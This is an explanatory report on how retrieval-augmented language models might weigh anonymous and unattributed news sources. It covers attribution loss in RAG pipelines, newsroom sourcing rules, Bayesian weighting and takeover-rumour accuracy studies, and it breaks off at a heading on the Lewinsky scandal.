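# How Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Should Weigh Anonymous and Unattributed Sources

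## What are anonymous and unattributed sources, and what does a retrieval system see of them?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies a language model with documents and the model answers from them. Chatbots that search the web before replying work this way. Many of the pages they find are news reports, which often rely on unnamed sources. An anonymous source is a person whose identity the journalist knows but the published report withholds. An unattributed claim is a statement for which the text gives no source, named or unnamed. The model receives claims of both kinds as ordinary text, often alongside copies from other sites, and its answer has to state them flatly, hedge them or leave them out.

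Little research has tested this exact question on language models. Older work in journalism, finance and psychology is about human readers and markets, so its findings may not fully apply to language models.

The example throughout is an invented takeover story. One newspaper, citing "two people familiar with the matter", reports that company A is in advanced talks to buy company B at $40 a share. Eleven sites repeat the story, one of them with an uncredited photograph of the two chief executives. Then somebody asks a chatbot whether A is buying B.

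### From the question to the cited answer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides a typical RAG system into seven stages. The first, indexing, takes place before anyone asks a question and turns raw web pages into clean text that a computer can search. Software has to separate the article from menus, advertisements, cookie banners and footers, a step that Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, calls a prerequisite for RAG. It then cuts the text into short passages, or chunks. For one test, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, cut 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about ten chunks per article. The system usually stores each chunk with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

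When the question arrives, the system turns it into one or more search queries, and may split a compound question into parts or add related terms. The search returns passages that share words with the query or are close to it in meaning. Embeddings are a coarse guide to relevance, so many systems add a second ranking, in which a slower model processes the question together with each candidate passage and gives a more precise score, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) explains. Relevance here means closeness to the question, so a site that copied the takeover story word for word can score as well as the newspaper that reported it.

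The system then drops duplicates, tries to cover different aspects of the question, perhaps favours recent pages, and places what remains in the model's input. The model writes its answer from that material and attaches citations.

Commercial products follow the same outline with variations. Google's Gemini decides whether a search would help, writes the queries, combines the results and returns an answer with inline citations. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search within it, so they need not rely on the first passage returned. They often consult more pages than they cite. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lets newer Claude models write code that filters the results before they enter the model's input.

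### What drops out on the way

A news page usually shows where its contents came from in several ways: a byline, a date, a description of the source, a photo credit, and a link to another outlet's original. These details can disappear at different points.

Some of these details are lost when software extracts the text. Foley's benchmark of 2,008 web pages records the publication date and, where identifiable, the author in separate fields from the main text, so a developer who indexes only the main text loses both. Extraction also drops parts of the main text. On the 1,497 pages of the development set, the best system recovered 76% of the short phrases that a correct extraction should contain, and a more cautious one, Goose3, recovered about half. Those pages include shops and forums as well as news, and extractors do better on plain articles. Foley did not measure the loss of photo credits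 or ownership notices, but extractors are designed to remove footers, where sites often name their owners.

Chunking removes more information. Banerjee and colleagues write that it typically discards authorship, date and section structure, and that a chunk on its own doesn't show where it appeared in the document. Their evidence comes from collections of scientific papers, where the loss hurt results on questions that named a paper by its author or title. They did not test source descriptions in news.

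Splitting a page into chunks can separate a claim from its source. The Associated Press, the American news agency, asks its reporters to restate an attribution in later paragraphs unless the context makes it perfectly clear. That is sensible for somebody reading from the top. But suppose the newspaper in the example mentions its "two people familiar with the matter" in the opening sentence and returns to the $40 price eight paragraphs later. The chunk with the price may then reach the model with no source attached, which turns an anonymously sourced claim into an unattributed one even though nobody at the newspaper did anything wrong.

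Developers can prevent much of this. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* keeps headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata, and Banerjee and colleagues built one version of their system that restores the title and abstract around each retrieved fragment.

The labels on search results contain less information than the pages they link to. Anthropic lists each result's address, title, date of last update and content, with no separate field for a byline or photo credit, although the content may include them. A Google citation gives an address, a title and a position in the answer, and in the company's own sample the "title" is just "aljazeera.com". OpenAI returns image results separately from the written answer, with a short description if the developer asks for one and one is available. A user who sees a site's name under a sentence cannot tell from the name whether that site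 did the reporting.

Even when a source description survives, it is useful only if the model recognises it as one. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 34 news articles containing 557 sourced statements. The models had to find each statement, classify its source (named person, named organisation, document, anonymous source or unnamed group) and pick out the words that explained why the source belonged in the story. They missed statements and confused source types, and did even worse at picking out the explanations. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which much stronger models have since replaced.

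### Who answers for the claim

"Anonymous" gets attached to at least five different situations, and they differ most in who can be held to account.

The takeover story starts with the ordinary kind of anonymous source, one whose identity the newsroom knows but withholds from readers. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* objects to calling such sources "anonymous" because few if any news stories use information from people whom the journalists cannot identify. Among other rules that newsrooms apply before publication, most require the reporter to tell an editor who the source is, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*. Readers can't check any of this and must rely on the outlet to vouch for the source, which it does by staking its own reputation. If the two people familiar with the matter were wrong, they answer to the newspaper, which in turn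 answers to the public. When a caller refuses to give a name to anyone, the Online News Association advises journalists to treat the tip as a starting point for reporting and to publish nothing based on it alone.

When an outlet reports that "A is in advanced talks to buy B" without naming or describing a source, the claim is the outlet's own assertion, and the outlet alone is responsible for it. The Associated Press requires attribution for disputable facts that its staff did not witness, gather or confirm themselves, so a missing source in its copy may mean that a reporter witnessed the event, while on a careless site it may mean that the writer guessed.

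An article without a byline does not name its writer, but it may name all of its sources, and the publisher still stands behind it. Wire services often leave bylines off routine items. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) mentions routine speeches, game stories and announcements, but requires a byline on any story that uses anonymous sources. A missing byline therefore means little on a sports result and more on a news agency's scoop about a takeover, unless the extraction software removed the byline.

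An anonymous publisher is a site whose owner and authors nobody can identify, so no known person or company is accountable for anything on the page. Such a site may cite "people familiar with the matter" just as a newspaper would, but it has no known reputation to back the claim. Named quotations on the site are slightly better, because a reader could in principle check them with the person quoted.

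The eleven follow-up stories in the example are reposts, meaning copies, licensed reprints or rewrites of another outlet's report that add no evidence of their own. The newspaper's story is the originating report, on which the others depend. Each reposting site is responsible for copying accurately and for deciding to run the story, while the newspaper is responsible for the two sources. *Using Confidential Sources*, RTDNA's guidance for broadcast journalists, tells reporters who pick up such a story to credit the outlet and describe its sources as clearly as possible. A rewrite that omits the credit looks like an independent report with its own sources. If a site calls a third person who confirms the story, it has added evidence, and its story is no longer a repost.

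These situations can overlap. An anonymous publisher can repost an article without a byline and remove the description of its source. Without a credit, the photograph of the two chief executives lacks the photographer's name, and often the date and place that would show whether it relates to a takeover.

### On the record, on background, deep background, off the record

How much a report can reveal about its source depends partly on the agreement between the source and the reporter. American journalists usually distinguish four levels of attribution.

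On the record, the reporter may quote the source by name. On background, the reporter may publish the information and describe the source without naming them, as in "two people familiar with the matter". These descriptions range from useful to nearly empty. A textbook page from Oxford University Press calls "a government employee" meaningless and prefers something like "a member of the House Appropriations Committee staff". Sources tend to push for vague descriptions, and sometimes for misleading ones. I. Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, asked Judith Miller of The New York Times to call him a "former Hill staffer" when he gave her classified information about Iraq. Miller agreed, though she later said she had planned to renegotiate, and she never wrote the story. The label would have been true, since Libby had worked in Congress in the late 1990s, but it would have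 hidden from readers that the White House was defending itself.

Deep background also removes the description of the source. The Associated Press lets its reporters use such information, but without attribution. The State Department forbids even "an unnamed source" and suggests wording such as "it is understood that". The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has nearly the same rule and adds that the information then counts as the reporter's own knowledge. Some unattributed sentences therefore come from senior officials whose role was left out on purpose, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones.

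"Off the record" means the reporter may not publish what the source said. In practice, some reporters use the information as a lead and look for someone else to confirm it.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative notes that seasoned journalists disagree about what the phrases mean, and it advises reporters to spell out each agreement in plain words. The conditions for speaking "on background" also vary. State Department officials choose how the reporter will describe them, whereas the Associated Press treats the conditions as negotiable. According to Oxford University Press, some people say "off the record" when they mean "on background". A model should not infer the exact conditions of an agreement from one of these phrases in an article.

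### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to reason about weight. It is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for the claim against four chances against it, a probability of one in five, or 20%. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds before the evidence often come from a base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out true.

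Suppose one in five claims of a certain kind is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A report then appears for one of these claims. Such reports appear for 30% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%. The report has more than doubled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true. The result would be the same if such reports appeared for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, because only the ratio matters. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, while a ratio below 1 lowers them.

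Accuracy figures are easy to misuse in this calculation. If researchers found that 43% of reports of this sort proved true, that base rate would already reflect the fact that the report appeared, so multiplying it by 3 would count the report twice. Further evidence requires another multiplication, but its ratio must be calculated with the earlier evidence taken as given, which matters a great deal when one site has copied another.

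The calculation also needs a definite claim, and the takeover story contains more than one. The talks may be real but collapse, or end in a purchase at a price other than $40. The person who asked the chatbot whether A is buying B probably wants to know about the purchase, but the newspaper has reported only talks and a price.

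## What do newsrooms require before they publish an unnamed source?

Before the newspaper in the takeover example printed what its two sources said, an editor would have asked who they were, how they knew about the talks and why they wouldn't give their names, at least if the paper works the way large news organisations say they do. Hardly any of that conversation appears in the article, so a language model, like any other reader, gets the claims with little of the checking behind them.

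### Conditions at the Associated Press

The Associated Press allows anonymous material on three conditions. The material must be information, not opinion or speculation, and vital to the report. It must be available only from a source who insists on anonymity. The source must be reliable and in a position to have accurate information. News Literacy Matters, a teaching site at the City University of New York, quotes a wording that also requires "direct knowledge". A manager who also knows the source's identity must approve the material. The agency routinely looks for more than one independent source.

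Most of the takeover story would meet these requirements. The talks and the $40 price are information, and companies negotiating in secret rarely confirm such details. If one of the two people had added that A was overpaying, the reporter would have to leave that out because it is an opinion. It is harder to tell whether the sources have direct knowledge, because "familiar with the matter" could describe either a banker working on the deal or a friend who only heard about it from the banker.

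That is why, under the agency's rules, reporters should also describe the source to readers as specifically as they can, give the source's motive when relevant, and explain how they obtained any leaked documents. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative gives an example from a bankruptcy story, where "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing" replaces "an anonymous source". The longer phrase still hides the name but shows how the person got the information. The Associated Press bans reporters from citing unnamed "analysts" or "diplomats" for views that are easy to find elsewhere, and from quoting social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown.

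One of the agency's own stories shows that a single article can support some claims better than others. In *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, Richer and Tucker (2026) reported that prosecutors had subpoenaed journalists at The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal and then withdrawn the subpoenas. They attributed this to "people familiar with the matter" who wanted anonymity "to discuss a non-public law enforcement action". The Post confirmed its part on the record, and the agency obtained a staff email in which the paper's editor named the reporter. For the Journal's part, Richer and Tucker cite only the unnamed people, without indicating whether they worked for the government or a newspaper. Someone who read only the headline would think that both parts had the same support.

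### The Times, Reuters and NPR

The New York Times rewrote its rules on anonymous sources in February 2004, after discovering that its reporter Jayson Blair had fabricated stories. The main change was that at least one editor had to know who each source was. Allan Siegal, the paper's standards editor, told WNYC that before the change, a reporter on a very sensitive story could promise a source that nobody else would ever find out who they were. The new policy made anonymity a last resort. Reporters also had to tell readers how the source knew the information, what the source's motives might be and why the paper was withholding the name.

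On the day the policy took effect, the Times ran a front-page account of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide's departure from Haiti that relied almost entirely on "a senior State Department official". Aristide disputed parts of it. Siegal said the story complied because it was the only account available at the time. His answer shows a problem with the last-resort rule, which is easiest to satisfy when there is nobody else to ask, and so nobody to contradict the source.

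In March 2016 the Times, which had recently had to correct an anonymously sourced story about a supposed criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, began requiring more senior editors to approve the use of unnamed sources. Its memo, which Poynter (2016) published in full, required one of three top editors to approve any story whose main news came entirely from unnamed people, after a discussion devoted solely to that story's sourcing. A department head or deputy had to approve every other use of unnamed sources, and direct quotations from them became rare. The paper accepted that it would lose an occasional scoop. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative now quotes Times wording that limits anonymous sources to newsworthy, credible information that the paper cannot report any other way.

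Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires reporters to talk to people on all sides of a deal and to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive. They may not write "sources" when they have only one. Reuters will run a story from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, if the person is trusted and has direct knowledge, but such stories need special authorisation. The source's agreement is with Reuters, not the individual reporter, so a supervisor with a legitimate reason can ask for the source's name.

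At NPR, the American public radio network, only certain senior editors can approve an anonymous source. They ask some of the same questions as the Associated Press, but they also require that the source face consequences that could damage their life or livelihood, which the AP doesn't list among its conditions (Ashford-Grooms, 2025, *Who said that?*). A junior banker who could lose a job over the takeover leak might meet that test, but an adviser who leaked the $40 price with the client's blessing to draw out a rival bidder would not.

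Many newspapers never allowed anonymous sources, according to a 2005 survey of American editors reported in Newswatch's *Many newspapers never permit use of anonymous sources* (2005).

### How often reporters follow the rules

Students at Columbia University's journalism school checked every anonymous citation in twelve issues of the Times against the paper's 2004 policy. Six issues were from just before the policy and six were from the autumn of 2007. Columbia Journalism Review's *About Those Anonymice* reports that 87% of the citations fell short of the requirements before the policy and 79% after it. In the later issues, 42% of anonymous citations gave opinion instead of fact, up from 38%. The level of uncorroborated anonymous sources rose by 7%.

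Twelve issues is a tiny sample, and one big Washington story could shift any of these figures. The students also used a broad definition that counted phrases such as "experts said", which almost never come with an explanation. Because they judged only what the paper printed, they could not see whether an editor had known the source's name or questioned the reporter.

The same study found that the daily number of anonymous citations fell by half, so the number that broke the rules fell by more than half, even though the failure rate only dropped from 87% to 79%. If the earlier issues had contained 100 anonymous citations, 87 would have broken the rules. The later issues would have contained 50, of which about 40 would have broken them.

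In an August 2010 memo, reproduced in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010), the Times standards editor Phil Corbett told staff that "we often stray from our own guidelines". The most common problem was the reason reporters gave readers for a source's anonymity. They had written that a source was "not authorized" to speak nearly 300 times in a year, an explanation Corbett considered close to useless. Other reasons were strange. *Anonymity* (Calame, 2005), a column by the paper's public editor, quotes an article in which an official praised progress on United Nations reform but stayed anonymous "to avoid undercutting the rationale" for appointing a new ambassador there.

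The rule that an editor must know the source's name seems to have been better enforced. Calame writes that Siegal picked at least three articles a day at random and asked the department head which editor knew the source. Douglas Jehl, who covered national security for the paper, told Calame that the process discouraged casual use of unnamed sources. So how well an article explains its use of an unnamed source is not a reliable sign of whether anyone vetted that source.

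In 1982, University of Iowa researchers interviewed reporters about stories they had written for half a dozen large American papers. In about a third of the stories, the reporters could easily have avoided the anonymous quotations, according to Nieman Reports (1984). Some reporters didn't know why their source needed protection, and others admitted that they could have talked the source into going on the record. These stories would have failed the last-resort test, whatever reason the papers gave readers.

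### How common anonymous sources are

Four months after the 2016 rules, Corbett estimated that the Times was using about 30% fewer anonymous sources. When iMediaEthics asked how he had arrived at the number, he said that he and a colleague ran "periodic searches" (*New York Times Says Anonymous Sources have Dropped 30%*). He had already warned that precise figures were hard to pin down, so the 30% is a rough in-house estimate of the decline.

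Matt Duffy and Ann Williams made the longest consistent count, examining 1,283 front-page stories in the Times and The Washington Post from 14 days in one year of each decade between 1958 and 2008. About a quarter of the stories used anonymous sources in 1958, almost half in 1978, after Watergate, and about a quarter again in 2008 (Poynter, 2011). Among stories with unnamed sources, the share using empty labels such as "reliable sources" fell from 34% in 1958 to under 3% in 2008. Only about a quarter of stories explained the anonymity in 2008, up from fewer than one in ten through 1998. *Reasons for Veiled Sources Spike after 2004 Scandals* (Gladney, Shapiro and Ray, 2013) also found a sharp rise in stated reasons at both papers after the new policies came in.

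Numbers for the 2020s are scarce. Pew Research Center's *Use of anonymous sources uncommon in early Biden coverage* examined stories from 25 large American outlets during the first 60 days of Joe Biden's presidency in 2021 and found at least one anonymous source in 11% of them. Fewer than 1% relied on anonymous sources alone. The share with at least one was 5% at outlets with right-leaning audiences and 13% at those with left-leaning ones. Pew included routine items, broadcasts and websites, while Duffy counted only the front pages of two papers with large Washington staffs, so the difference between Duffy's quarter and Pew's 11% doesn't show a decline.

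*Is NPR using more anonymous sources in the Trump II era?* (McBride, 2025) gives an impression of anonymous sourcing during the second Trump administration, but no count. McBride, NPR's public editor, searched the network's archive for phrases such as "asked to remain anonymous" and saw no obvious increase in anonymity in coverage of the White House and Congress, but more in stories about immigrants, students and people who feared losing their jobs. NPR's chief Washington editor thought his desk might be using fewer anonymous sources, because this White House no longer gave it the "authorized leaks" that politicians use to test public reaction.

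### When an outlet's word is worth something

All these rules support the argument that readers can rely on a newsroom to vouch for an unnamed source. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust Anonymous Sources?* compares this to trusting an honourable friend to have judged a stranger before repeating the stranger's claim.

Under Bayes' rule, an outlet's decision to publish an unnamed source's claim is evidence for the claim only to the extent that its editors reject false claims more often than true ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that editors publish 80% of the true claims that reporters bring them from unnamed sources and 40% of the false ones. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the claim is true. If editors published 80% of both, publication would leave the odds unchanged, however famous the newspaper.

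No one can estimate that habit for an outlet without a record, such as an anonymous publisher. A new site run by known journalists is in a better position, because the journalists at least have reputations from earlier jobs to lose.

The argument also holds only if mistakes hurt the newsrooms that make them. In 2005 Newsweek had to retract a report that interrogators at Guantanamo Bay had desecrated the Quran, after its anonymous source backed away from the claim, and the White House publicly criticised the magazine. But many claims from unnamed people are never tested by later events. In April 2025 NPR reported, citing an anonymous source, that the White House was looking to replace Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He still had the job six months later. NPR stood by the story, which may well have been right, since officials can look for a replacement and then stop. McBride wanted an editor's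 note explaining what had happened, because readers could not tell how close the source had been to the decision. Likewise, if no deal follows the takeover story, outsiders may never learn whether the talks collapsed or never took place, and a newspaper that got it wrong might never have to correct it.

Some outlets break their own rules. The Columbia figures and Corbett's memo both concern a newspaper with some of the strictest written standards in the business. A policy on an outlet's website describes what its editors intend, but it doesn't prove that they followed it on a particular story. The article itself is better evidence because it may show how many sources there were, how they knew, and whether a document or a named person supports them.

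A reporter who has independently checked a story may still need the anonymous source, because the second person who confirms it often wants anonymity too, and a document may confirm only part of what the source said. The Prindle Institute's essay therefore seems to go too far when it argues that vetting can't involve independent verification, since a reporter who had that could drop the anonymous source. The essay is more convincing when it argues that an outlet's promise gives readers who already distrust the press no reason to believe the source, and that it would be irrational for them to act as if it did.

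### The case against anonymity, and the case for it

Two reputable newspapers gave critics of anonymous sourcing a good example when they published incompatible stories about an American strike on a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean. The Washington Post cited two anonymous sources for a report that Hegseth had ordered the killing of everyone aboard, including survivors. The Times then cited five for a report that he had never said what should happen to survivors. The White House issued denials. Washington Examiner's *Can we please stop it with the ‘sources say’ reporting?* argues that the public had no way to choose between the two reports. The Times's larger number of sources doesn't settle the question, because nobody outside the newsrooms knows which sources were in the room or whether the two newspapers relied on some of the same people. The Examiner accepts that anonymous sources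 have exposed real crimes, but says reporters should support them with other evidence, such as a document, a photograph or a knowledgeable person who will speak on the record.

Critics also object to how anonymity affects sources' behavior. Siegal, who helped write the Times rules, told WNYC that some sources put out information without taking responsibility for it and then feel free to change their story. Officials even use anonymity to offer praise. Calame found a White House official who told the Times that the president would choose a Supreme Court justice on principle, but declined to be named.

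Defenders of anonymous sources reply that giving them up would be worse. Bill Keller, then the executive editor of the Times, called doing so "high-minded foolishness", a remark that the conservative blog Power Line quotes and attacks. He argued that some people risk their jobs, prosecution or their lives by talking to a reporter. The Associated Press cites Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as stories that anonymous sources brought to light. In a more ordinary case, NPR withheld the surname and employer of a woman who lost her job after criticising the activist Charlie Kirk following his assassination, because it feared that naming either would expose her to more harassment.

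Both sides describe real practices, and "a person familiar with the matter" can refer to either a frightened employee or a press officer promoting a particular message. The Associated Press itself complains of a "lesser variety of anonymity", in which paid spokespeople find it inconvenient to put their names to official information.

Legal pressure has strengthened the defenders' argument in the past two years. In April 2025 then US Attorney General Pam Bondi ended a policy that had protected journalists' phone records from secret seizure in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her devices. The following month the Justice Department subpoenaed freelance reporter Matthew Cole for testimony and notes about a Times story on a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance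 reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*. In July the department sought testimony and phone records from Times journalists who had written about security concerns over the president's new plane. It dropped those demands after a federal judge challenged nearly every part of its approach, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026).

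The government says it is pursuing the officials who leak. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in June that reporters "are not our targets" but that people trusted with the nation's secrets must not share them with the press.

Private citizens can also use the courts to try to identify sources. In 2017 Catherine Herridge of Fox News reported on an FBI investigation into Yanping Chen, a scientist whom the government never charged. Chen sued the FBI and the Justice Department for mishandling her information, and subpoenaed Herridge to identify her source. Herridge refused, and the court fined her $800 a day. A judge suspended the fine in August 2026 while she petitions the Supreme Court, which could decide as early as December whether to hear the case. Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that investigative reporting would be gravely damaged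 if the Court declined. Stern works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group that also runs the Press Freedom Tracker. Chen's side has a serious argument too, since someone whose file an official wrongfully leaked may have no other way to prove it.

Editors insist on knowing a source's name because it makes fabrication harder. In these cases, though, the rule also adds to the source's risk, since a court could order each editor who learns the name to reveal it. A cautious source may therefore decide to say nothing.

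### What the public accepts

Most Americans take a position close to the newsroom codes. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020) reports a survey of 10,300 adults conducted that February and March. In it, 67% said it was acceptable for journalists to use anonymous sources only in special cases, 15% said it was always acceptable, and 18% said it never was. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say "never" (29% against 8%).

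In the same survey, 68% said an anonymous source has at least some influence on how credible they find a story. This measures attitudes, so it can't show whether readers doubt the right stories. To judge which stories to doubt, readers would need to know why the reporter withheld the name and how the source got the information, but only 42% of Americans told Pew that news organisations do a good job of explaining how they find and choose their sources.

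## How often do anonymously sourced reports turn out to be true?

To measure this, a researcher needs a fair sample of anonymously sourced reports and has to find out what happened in each case. Finding out is often impossible, because later events never settle many such claims. Takeover rumours are an exception, because a company that wants to buy another listed company eventually has to announce its offer, so anyone can look up whether a rumour led to one. Most of the available figures come from finance researchers who checked takeover rumours this way.

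### What became of 501 merger rumours

In *Rumor Has It* (2015), Ahern and Sosyura followed 501 merger rumours published between 2000 and 2011. They began by searching the 33 largest American newspapers in Factiva, a news database, for articles that combined a deal word such as "takeover" or "bid" with a word such as "rumor", "speculation" or "talks". They then read the results to pick out the articles that reported merger rumours.

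Ahern and Sosyura then looked for the originating report of each rumour. A reporter who repeats a rumour usually credits the outlet that had it first, so they followed the credits through foreign newspapers, small outlets and newspaper blogs until they reached an article that credited nobody else. They checked the week before it for anything earlier. Where an article gave no credit, they searched backwards for the first mention. They ended up with 2,142 articles on the 501 rumours, or about three follow-ups for every originating report.

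Finally, they searched a database of merger bids. They counted a rumour as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the target company within a year, whether or not the deal went through. By that standard 167 of the 501 rumours were accurate. Stricter definitions give much lower rates:

| What has to follow the originating report | Share of the 501 rumours |
|---|---|
| A public bid within a year | 33.3% |
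| A public bid within six months | 27.5% |
| A public bid within a month | 15.8% |
| A public bid from a bidder the article named | 15% |
| A public bid within a month from a bidder the article named | 8.4% |

Someone who asks a chatbot whether A is buying B cares who the buyer is, so the 15% figure is more relevant than the 33.3%. Fewer than half of the rumours that drew a bid had named the right bidder, partly because many articles named no bidder.

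All these definitions count a report of real talks as inaccurate if the talks collapse before anyone makes a public bid. Ahern and Sosyura acknowledge the problem. They couldn't observe private negotiations, so they looked at public bids that the bidder later withdrew, and found that bids for well-known companies were no more likely to be withdrawn than others. That helps their comparison between well-known and obscure targets, but it doesn't show how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumours described real talks. The 33.3% accuracy rate isn't a safe minimum either, because a company can attract an unrelated bid eleven months after a baseless rumour, which would then count as accurate.

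The rate also moved around a good deal from year to year, from 24% in 2003 to 49% in 2005.

### Which rumours came true

Ahern and Sosyura classed 51% of the originating reports as speculation. Their example is a 1993 front-page story in which the Seattle Times called the idea that General Electric could buy Boeing "not entirely far-fetched". General Electric never made a bid. Only 27% of the reports described companies as being in talks, and another 9% mentioned preliminary talks.

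To find out which features went with accuracy, Ahern and Sosyura used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a bid when the other features in the calculation stay the same. Their coefficients convert into the following multipliers, where a number above 1 means that a bid was more likely:

| Feature of the originating report | Odds of a bid multiplied by |
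|---|---|
| Says the companies are in talks (compared with speculation) | 3.7 |
| Target company confirms the rumour (compared with declining to comment) | 3.4 |
| A reporter on the story has a journalism degree | 3.2 |
| Says the companies are in preliminary talks (compared with speculation) | 2.1 |
| States a takeover price | 1.9 |
| A reporter on the story specialises in the target's industry | 1.8 |
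| Each additional possible bidder named | 1.1 |
| Target owns one of the world's most valuable brands | 0.6 |
| Target is larger by one standard deviation | 0.6 |
| Weak words make up one more percentage point of the text | 0.4 |

The figures for industry specialism and for valuable brands are the least certain, because neither quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only about 3% of companies confirmed a rumour, so the figure for confirmation is based on only a few cases.

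These multipliers apply to odds, not probabilities. For example, a rumour that would otherwise have a one-in-three chance of leading to a bid has odds of 1 to 2, and a stated price raises those odds to roughly even.

"Weak words" are terms such as "maybe", "perhaps", "appears" and "could", which made up about 0.75% of the average article. An article with a full percentage point more would be very hesitant. A more typical difference of half a point lowers the odds that the report is true by about a third. Reporters seem to have known when they had little evidence and hedged accordingly.

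The newspaper story in the takeover example mentions advanced talks and a price of $40 a share, so it should be more likely to be true than the average rumour in the sample. Ahern and Sosyura don't give an accuracy rate for rumours with both details.

More experienced reporters were also more accurate. With age as a rough measure of experience, the regression implies that a 41-year-old reporter's rumours had about 40% better odds of coming true than a 32-year-old's. Individual reporters differed even more. Bids followed 15 of the 24 rumours that Dennis Berman broke, mostly for The Wall Street Journal, but only 3 of the 13 from another reporter at the same paper.

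A newspaper's age, circulation and type of ownership did not predict whether its rumours came true. At The Wall Street Journal, 39% of 158 rumours came true, and at The New York Times, 29% of 38 did. Reuters has strict written rules on sources, but its rate was 19% of 26, while Bloomberg's was 80%, though of only ten. With numbers this small, the gaps may reflect the kinds of rumour each outlet chose to run as much as how well it checked them. Still, they are a reason not to treat an outlet's fame as a measure of its accuracy.

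Investors noticed only some of this. On the day a rumour appeared, the target's shares rose by 6.9% more than the market if the rumour later came true and by 3.0% if it didn't. Over the next ten days the average target gave back 1.4 percentage points, a sign that investors had believed the average rumour a little too much. The stated price, the stage of the talks and the weak words still helped to predict a bid after Ahern and Sosyura allowed for the first day's share price movement, so investors had overlooked some of the clues in the article.

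### Named and unnamed sources compared

For this report's question, the most relevant number in the study is also one of the weakest.

Ahern and Sosyura recorded 92% of the rumours as anonymous, which leaves about 40 with an identified source. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The anonymous rumours had about 1.4 times the odds of being accurate, but a gap at least that large would appear about 60% of the time if anonymity made no difference. The range of effects consistent with the data, calculated from the published figures, runs from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by five. The result therefore doesn't support either marking down every unnamed source or ignoring whether a source is named.

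Ahern and Sosyura called a rumour anonymous if the article identified no specific source, so the category mixes anonymous sources with unattributed claims. "Two people familiar with the matter" and "there is talk on Wall Street" both count as anonymous. The identified sources included stock analysts and portfolio managers, who may have been guessing. If so, they were not obviously more reliable than an unnamed banker working on the deal.

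They also built the sample by searching for words such as "rumor", "speculation" and "talks", so they would have been more likely to find articles that expressed uncertainty. A confident story that one company "will announce a deal to buy another on Monday, according to people briefed on the plan" might contain none of those words. If such stories are more reliable, as seems likely, the study understates how often well-sourced deal reports come true.

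When the article identified no source, the target's shares rose about two percentage points more on the first day. Investors may have taken anonymity as a hint of inside information, although it had no detectable connection with whether a bid followed.

### Other counts of takeover rumours

An older and much smaller study found a somewhat higher rate. Pound and Zeckhauser (1990), in *Clearly Heard on the Street*, studied 42 rumours from a Wall Street Journal column between 1983 and 1985, and found that 18 of the companies (43%) received a bid within a year. They included only columns that led with the rumour, were almost entirely about it and reported a consensus among analysts, which excluded a lot of idle talk. Only two of the bids came within 50 days. Pound and Zeckhauser concluded that few of the rumours had started as leaks about imminent deals. Most seem to have come from market professionals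 who noticed unusual trading or a large investor building up a stake.

Chou, Tian and Yin (2015) report a still higher share in *Takeover Rumors*. Of 519 American companies that a commercial deals database listed as the subject of takeover rumours between 1990 and 2008, 254 (49%) attracted at least one formal bid. The database exists mainly to record deals, so it may well be more likely to include rumours that ended in one.

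More recent samples show lower accuracy. *Does Speculative News Hurt Productivity?* (Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which 70% to 90% of takeover rumours did not lead to a takeover, and a finding that 70% of such rumours began as opinion pieces or as speculation in the press, on social media or on blogs. *Rumor rationales* (Betton, Davis and Walker, 2018) examined 2,074 first-published takeover rumours and found that most were inaccurate, but that the justification an article gave for expecting a takeover helped predict whether one would follow.

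The share of takeover rumours that lead to a bid ranges from about one in ten to about one in two, depending on which rumours the researchers included. None of these figures is a base rate for anonymously sourced news in general. Even for takeovers, different base rates apply to a report of advanced talks and a columnist's hunch.

The amount of attention a rumour gets is a doubtful guide to whether it is true. Jia, Redigolo and colleagues found that merger rumours with more activity on Twitter moved share prices more, but were no more likely to come true. The extra price movement took eight weeks to reverse. Ahern and Sosyura, by contrast, found that each additional article on the day a rumour broke was associated with 18% higher odds of a bid. They didn't separate articles that had their own sources from articles that repeated the first one, so the result could reflect several newsrooms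 learning of the same real talks.

### Anonymous sources in the Lewinsky scandal

Takeover studies measure only whether a bid followed, so they can't show which parts of a report tend to be wrong. A study of one political scandal is more useful for that.

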